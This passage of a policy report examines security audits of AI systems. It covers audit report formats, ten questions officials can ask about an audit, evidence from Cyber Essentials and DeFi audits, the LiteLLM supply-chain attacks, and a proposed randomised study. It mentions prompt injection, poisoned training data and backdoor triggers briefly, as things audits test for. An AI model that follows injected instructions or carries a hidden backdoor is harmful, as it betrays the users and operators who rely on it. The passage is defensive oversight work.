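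Musser and colleagues recommended in 2023 that governments go beyond writing standards by providing test facilities or making audits possible. A public facility could run the same attacks on competing products, keep some of those attacks secret, and organise proficiency tests for auditors. Storing several companies' model weights there would make it an attractive target for thieves, so it may be safer to run some tests on the developers' own servers.

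A standard report format adds little work because auditors should already have the information. A regulator could reject any report that leaves out the threat model, the version tested or the access the auditor had. Gekker and colleagues warn, however, that companies may learn to satisfy a checklist without improving their defences. Regulators should therefore require specific facts instead of yes-or-no answers. An auditor could answer "yes" to "Did you use adaptive attacks?" after one afternoon's work, but would find it harder to hide how little was done if they had to report how many hours the testers spent and what the testers knew about the defence.

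A register becomes more useful when a regulator adds the results of repeated audits, because customers can then see which auditors' findings were confirmed. Officials would have to account for the number and difficulty of the audits. An auditor who takes on only simple systems may have a better record than one who examines complicated ones.

Incident reports can show where an audit failed in practice. According to Carahsoft, developers in Illinois will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the 40 fraudulent refunds that attackers might get from the bank's assistant in a year would be far too minor to report under this rule. Musser and colleagues note that many security teams lack the machine learning expertise to recognise an attack, and that companies may have little incentive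 to disclose one. A lack of reports therefore doesn't show that a company's defences work.

Some companies would share more if the reports were confidential. Musser and colleagues found that industry and government participants supported regular exchanges of information but lacked a specialised, trusted forum for them. Confidential reports could help other defenders quickly, though customers would not learn which company had been attacked. A regulator could publish the type of attack straight away and name the company after it had fixed the weakness.

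Liability penalizes false claims, but someone still has to discover them. It works best against precise claims. If a company says that fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded when its own logs show 9%, an investigator can prove the claim false. A vague claim such as "independently audited" is much harder to challenge. Making auditors liable too would encourage them to be careful, but it could also raise their fees, fill their reports with disclaimers and drive small specialist firms out of a market that already has too few.

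A government with little money could start with the report format and the register. Both are cheap, and a second team needs much of the information in the report to repeat an audit. But these measures alone only let the government check paperwork, so it should also repeat some audits, starting with those of the systems that could do the most harm.

### Ten questions to ask about an audit report

An official can ask these questions without knowing how to attack a model. The auditor should be able to answer each one in plain language.

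1. **Which requirements did the auditor check, and who set the pass mark?** A company that sets its own limit, especially after seeing the results, can choose one it is sure to meet.
2. **Which version did the auditor test, and how do we know customers are using it?** A new model, prompt or filter can undo a defence, and the company may have supplied a safer copy for the test.
3. **What kind of attacker did the tests assume?** A system that resists a stranger with an email account may be defenceless against an employee who can change the training data.
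4. **Did the testers design attacks for this particular defence, and how long did they have?** Defences that stop nearly every old attack often fail against new ones, so a rerun of a published list is weak evidence.
5. **How many attacks did they try, and what counted as a success?** No successes in 20 attempts says little about rare failures, and a narrow definition of success can hide harmful results.
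6. **What did the auditor leave out or have no access to?** The weakest part of a system may be one that the company refused to show, such as the original training of a model it bought.
7. **How did the auditor look for poisoned data and backdoors?** Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so the auditor needs evidence about where the data and model came from and who could change them.
8. **If an attack succeeds, what is the worst it can do, and what would stop it?** The same success rate could mean a few bad summaries or a large theft, depending on what the system is allowed to do.
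9. **Who chose and paid the auditor, and what else has the auditor sold to the company?** An auditor who hopes for more work, or who helped build the defence, has a reason to overlook its faults.
10. **What did the company fix, and who tested the repair?** A company can block the exact attacks in the report while leaving the weakness in place, so someone should try new versions of them.

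## Are audited systems harder to attack?

Lawmakers who require audits, and companies that pay for them, assume that an audit makes a system harder to attack. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that tests this by comparing attacks on audited and unaudited AI systems, although an obscure one may exist. Brundage and colleagues propose what a good audit should contain but have no data on what audits achieve.

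Researchers could attack audited and unaudited systems and compare the success rates, or count the real attacks that succeeded against each group. Either way, they would have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek audits.

Audited companies can suffer fewer successful attacks even if audits do nothing, because careful companies may be more likely to get audited. Suppose that each year attackers succeed against 5% of careful companies and 15% of careless ones, whether or not they are audited. If 300 careful and 100 careless companies are audited, attackers succeed against 30 of those 400. If the unaudited group has 100 careful and 300 careless companies, attackers succeed against 50. The audited group then suffers 40% fewer successful attacks. The comparison can also make audits look less effective than they are, because companies with the most to steal may hire auditors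 and also attract the best attackers.

### The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme

The nearest evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity. Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, certifies organisations for controls in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and security updates. At the basic level, an assessor checks the organisation's own answers about these controls. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also tests its systems.

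The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology paid consultants to evaluate the Cyber Essentials scheme. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites insurance data from 2022, in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that in October 2024 a minister put the figure at 92%.

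The two groups can still differ in size, trade or caution even though they share a policy. The Record reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, and a group that small is unlikely to be typical. The number of claims matters too, because an 80% fall could be a drop from ten claims to two.

The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, now attributes the 92% figure to organisations with the "controls in place", which is a different claim because many organisations have the controls without a certificate. In a 2023 survey that DSIT cites, 20% of businesses said they followed the controls in all five areas.

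The consultants surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. They asked about things like confidence rather than trying to measure the fall in successful attacks, because attacks can be rare and victims may hide them. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection, but the organisations without certificates were about as confident in their own security. The consultants could not match the two groups in detail, and they call establishing causality "extremely difficult".

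Research by Such and colleagues, which DSIT also cites, tested the controls directly. In 2015 they examined 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The controls mitigated 99% of them, and none were mitigated without the controls. In 2019 they found 137 vulnerabilities at 20 small and medium-sized companies. The controls fully mitigated 69% of these and partly mitigated another 29%. This is good evidence that the controls work against known vulnerabilities, but not that certification causes companies to adopt them. Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway.

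Certification of a management system seems to be even weaker evidence. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. Of 53 surveyed organisations certified to it but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five sets of Cyber Essentials controls.

### Audits of financial software

Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of financial services that run as programs on a blockchain. Many DeFi thefts and audits are public, so researchers can compare audited services with unaudited ones. *SoK* (2022), a survey of DeFi attacks, did this for 776 services. Attackers had exploited 23 of the 563 audited services (4.1%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.5%).

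This is the most direct comparison of its kind, and it favours audits by a factor of almost four. The researchers call it a rough approximation because it rests on only 56 attacked services. They did not adjust for how careful the developers were. Their list of audits was also compiled after the attacks, so it may include services that were audited only after a theft, which would make audits look less useful than they are.

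Among services that had been attacked, the researchers also found no strong evidence that preventive defences, which included both audits and emergency stop functions, reduced the harm (*p* = 0.21). The two results can both be right, since an audit might make a theft less likely without making it smaller. The analysis could also have missed a real effect because the sample was small.

Counting only victims can be misleading. In the same data, 41% of the 56 services attacked had an audit, compared with 73% of all the services, so audited services were underrepresented among the victims. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) found that 105 of 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026 hit services with at least one public audit. That count alone can't show whether the audits helped, because it leaves out audited services that suffered no theft.

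Beyer, who works for an audit firm, also compared audit findings with the causes of financial losses. Errors in a program's logic, poor code quality and weak input checks accounted for 37.6% of audit findings but only 3.8% of losses. Stolen keys and phishing caused about 44% of losses but hardly appear in audit reports. Auditors may be looking in the wrong place, or they may have found many of the logic errors before thieves could use them.

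Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, checked whether auditors had examined the part that attackers used. In 46 of the 68 incidents at projects with a known audit, that part was outside the scope of every audit. In 20, it was within the scope of at least one audit, and the remaining two were unclear. Among the 20, the most relevant audit was typically 18 months old. Two of the researchers work for ack3, which sells reviews that extend beyond the agreed code, so the company gains if customers distrust narrow audits. The researchers say they cannot determine from their data how effective audits are.

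### LiteLLM and the disputed certificates

LiteLLM is software that many applications use to reach language models from different companies. In March 2026, attackers put malware that steals passwords and keys into two of its releases. The company behind LiteLLM had used a startup called Delve for its security certification. According to Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a whistleblower accused Delve of producing fraudulent audit reports and fabricating evidence for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of this. LiteLLM said it would renew its certificates through one of Delve's competitors (Blasting News, *LiteLLM abbandona Delve dopo l'attacco e le accuse di frode nelle certificazioni*, 2026).

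On 21 October attackers compromised LiteLLM again. They took over three engineers' accounts and used one to start a malicious release, another to approve it and the third to delete the records, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026) reports that the company traced the attack to a master key that had been in a public code repository since May. It is unclear whether LiteLLM had new certificates by the time of this attack.

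Neither attack shows that audits fail. If the allegations are true of LiteLLM's own certificates, nobody had properly audited the company before March. But worthless certificates would distort any study that compares certified companies with uncertified ones. Suppose a real audit halves the yearly rate of successful attacks, from 10% to 5%. If 30% of certificates are worthless, the rate among certified companies will be 6.5%, and audits will seem to reduce attacks by only 35%.

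### What carries over to adversarial machine learning?

The insurance figures are a poor guide to attacks on models. Cyber Essentials requires organisations to install existing security fixes, but many AML weaknesses have no complete fix. The scheme is also aimed at common, unsophisticated attacks that look for any unprotected system, whereas an adaptive attacker studies a specific one. Audits might still help against crude attacks on AI, such as people wearing masks to fool a face recognition service.

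The evidence on ordinary controls applies better to the software and permissions around a model than to the model itself. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) examined 52 publicly reported incidents involving language models and AI agents. The researchers judged that measures like input and output filters, limits on permissions and isolated test environments could have fully prevented 40 of them. That count may be too high, because incidents often look more preventable in hindsight and filters often fail against adaptive attacks. But an auditor can check permissions and isolation reliably, and a company can usually fix them.

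An audit may therefore reduce the damage from attacks more than it reduces their success rate. When the invented bank removed the timer that paid large refunds without approval, its possible yearly loss fell from €80,000 to €4,000, while the attack success rate stayed at 0.8%. A study that measured only the success rate would have found no benefit from the audit.

The DeFi findings on scope probably apply to AI audits too. An audit of a model's resistance to prompt injection would not normally include a search of public repositories for the company's keys, and a stolen key could let an attacker replace the model.

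### Do audits encourage box-ticking?

Critics say that companies prepare for the audit instead of the attacker, producing the documents an auditor will ask for, taking the certificate as proof that they are safe, and neglecting whatever the standard leaves out. The gap studies of AI frameworks did find such omissions. Motives are also a concern, because the most common reasons for getting Cyber Essentials were outside demands, such as a customer's contract, rather than a wish to be more secure.

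Defenders of audits reply that without them, many companies would have no inventory, logs or test records, and so could not find out what an attacker had reached. DSIT's findings on Cyber Essentials give this argument some support. Of the organisations that had never held a Cyber Essentials certificate, 72% used no other security scheme or standard. Some certificate holders told interviewers that certification had exposed gaps they had not known about, and 76% of holders had taken precautions beyond the required controls.

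Certificate holders rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never been in the scheme. This counts against the claim that certification makes companies complacent, though worried companies may simply be more likely to get certified.

It isn't enough for an auditor to check that a company keeps logs. LiteLLM kept them, but according to Help Net Security, the company believed that the attackers found the engineers' access tokens in the logs of one of its own systems, and the attackers deleted records that would have helped investigators.

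| Record | A check that a company can pass on paper | A check that is harder to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Does a list of systems and keys exist? | Search the company's public code and servers for anything missing from the list |
| Logs | Is logging switched on? | Look for passwords in the logs, and try to delete an entry from an engineer's account |
| Test records | Is there a test report for each release? | Repeat some of the attacks on the current version |

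The reply to the charge that audits are box-ticking is convincing when auditors do the checks in the last column. Even then, most of the benefit comes during and after an attack, because a good log helps a company stop and investigate a prompt injection but doesn't make the model less likely to follow the injected instructions.

### A study that could settle it

Suppose 200 companies with similar customer-service assistants all want an audit. Researchers pair them by model, permissions and size of security team, then toss a coin to decide which company in each pair is audited now and which waits a year. Since every company asked for an audit, the two groups should be about equally careful.

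Six months after the first audits, a team that doesn't know which companies have had one attacks all 200 assistants, using isolated copies. The attacks have to be adaptive, so the messages will differ, but the team should use the same goals, methods, tools and number of tries for every assistant. Tools alone can make a large difference. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors had a mean attack success rate of 4.0% without AI assistance and 14.2% with it. An automated attacker running on a fixed version of a model would be easier to keep constant than people, who learn as they go. The auditors and companies shouldn't see the attacks in advance.

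The team could also attack every assistant before the audits, to measure the change in each. Suppose the success rate falls from 20% to 12% in the audited group and from 20% to 17% in the waiting group, perhaps because the model's supplier released an update. The audits would then account for only 5 of the 8 percentage points by which the audited group's rate fell. But if the testers find a way to steal customers' money in the first round, they can hardly withhold it from the companies for a year. Once they report it, both groups will fix the fault, and the study will no longer compare audited companies with ones left alone. It may be better to skip the first round and rely on the coin toss to make the groups comparable.

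Two hundred companies would be enough only if audits have a large effect. If the team can break 60% of unaudited assistants and 40% of audited ones, a study with 100 companies in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the team can break 50% of audited assistants, the study would need nearly 400 companies in each group for the same chance. Counting how many of 100 attack scenarios succeed against each assistant would give more information per company than recording only whether the team broke it. The team should also measure how much each successful attack could cost, how long the company takes to stop it, and how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes.

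A third group could receive the price of an audit to spend on security as it likes. If its assistants were just as hard to attack as the audited ones, customers might still want audits for the information, but audits would improve security no more than spending the money directly.

A government that plans to make audits compulsory could get much of this evidence cheaply by randomly choosing which companies must comply in the first year and which in the second. It would have to decide this before the law takes effect, because once every company has had an audit, no unaudited group is left for comparison.
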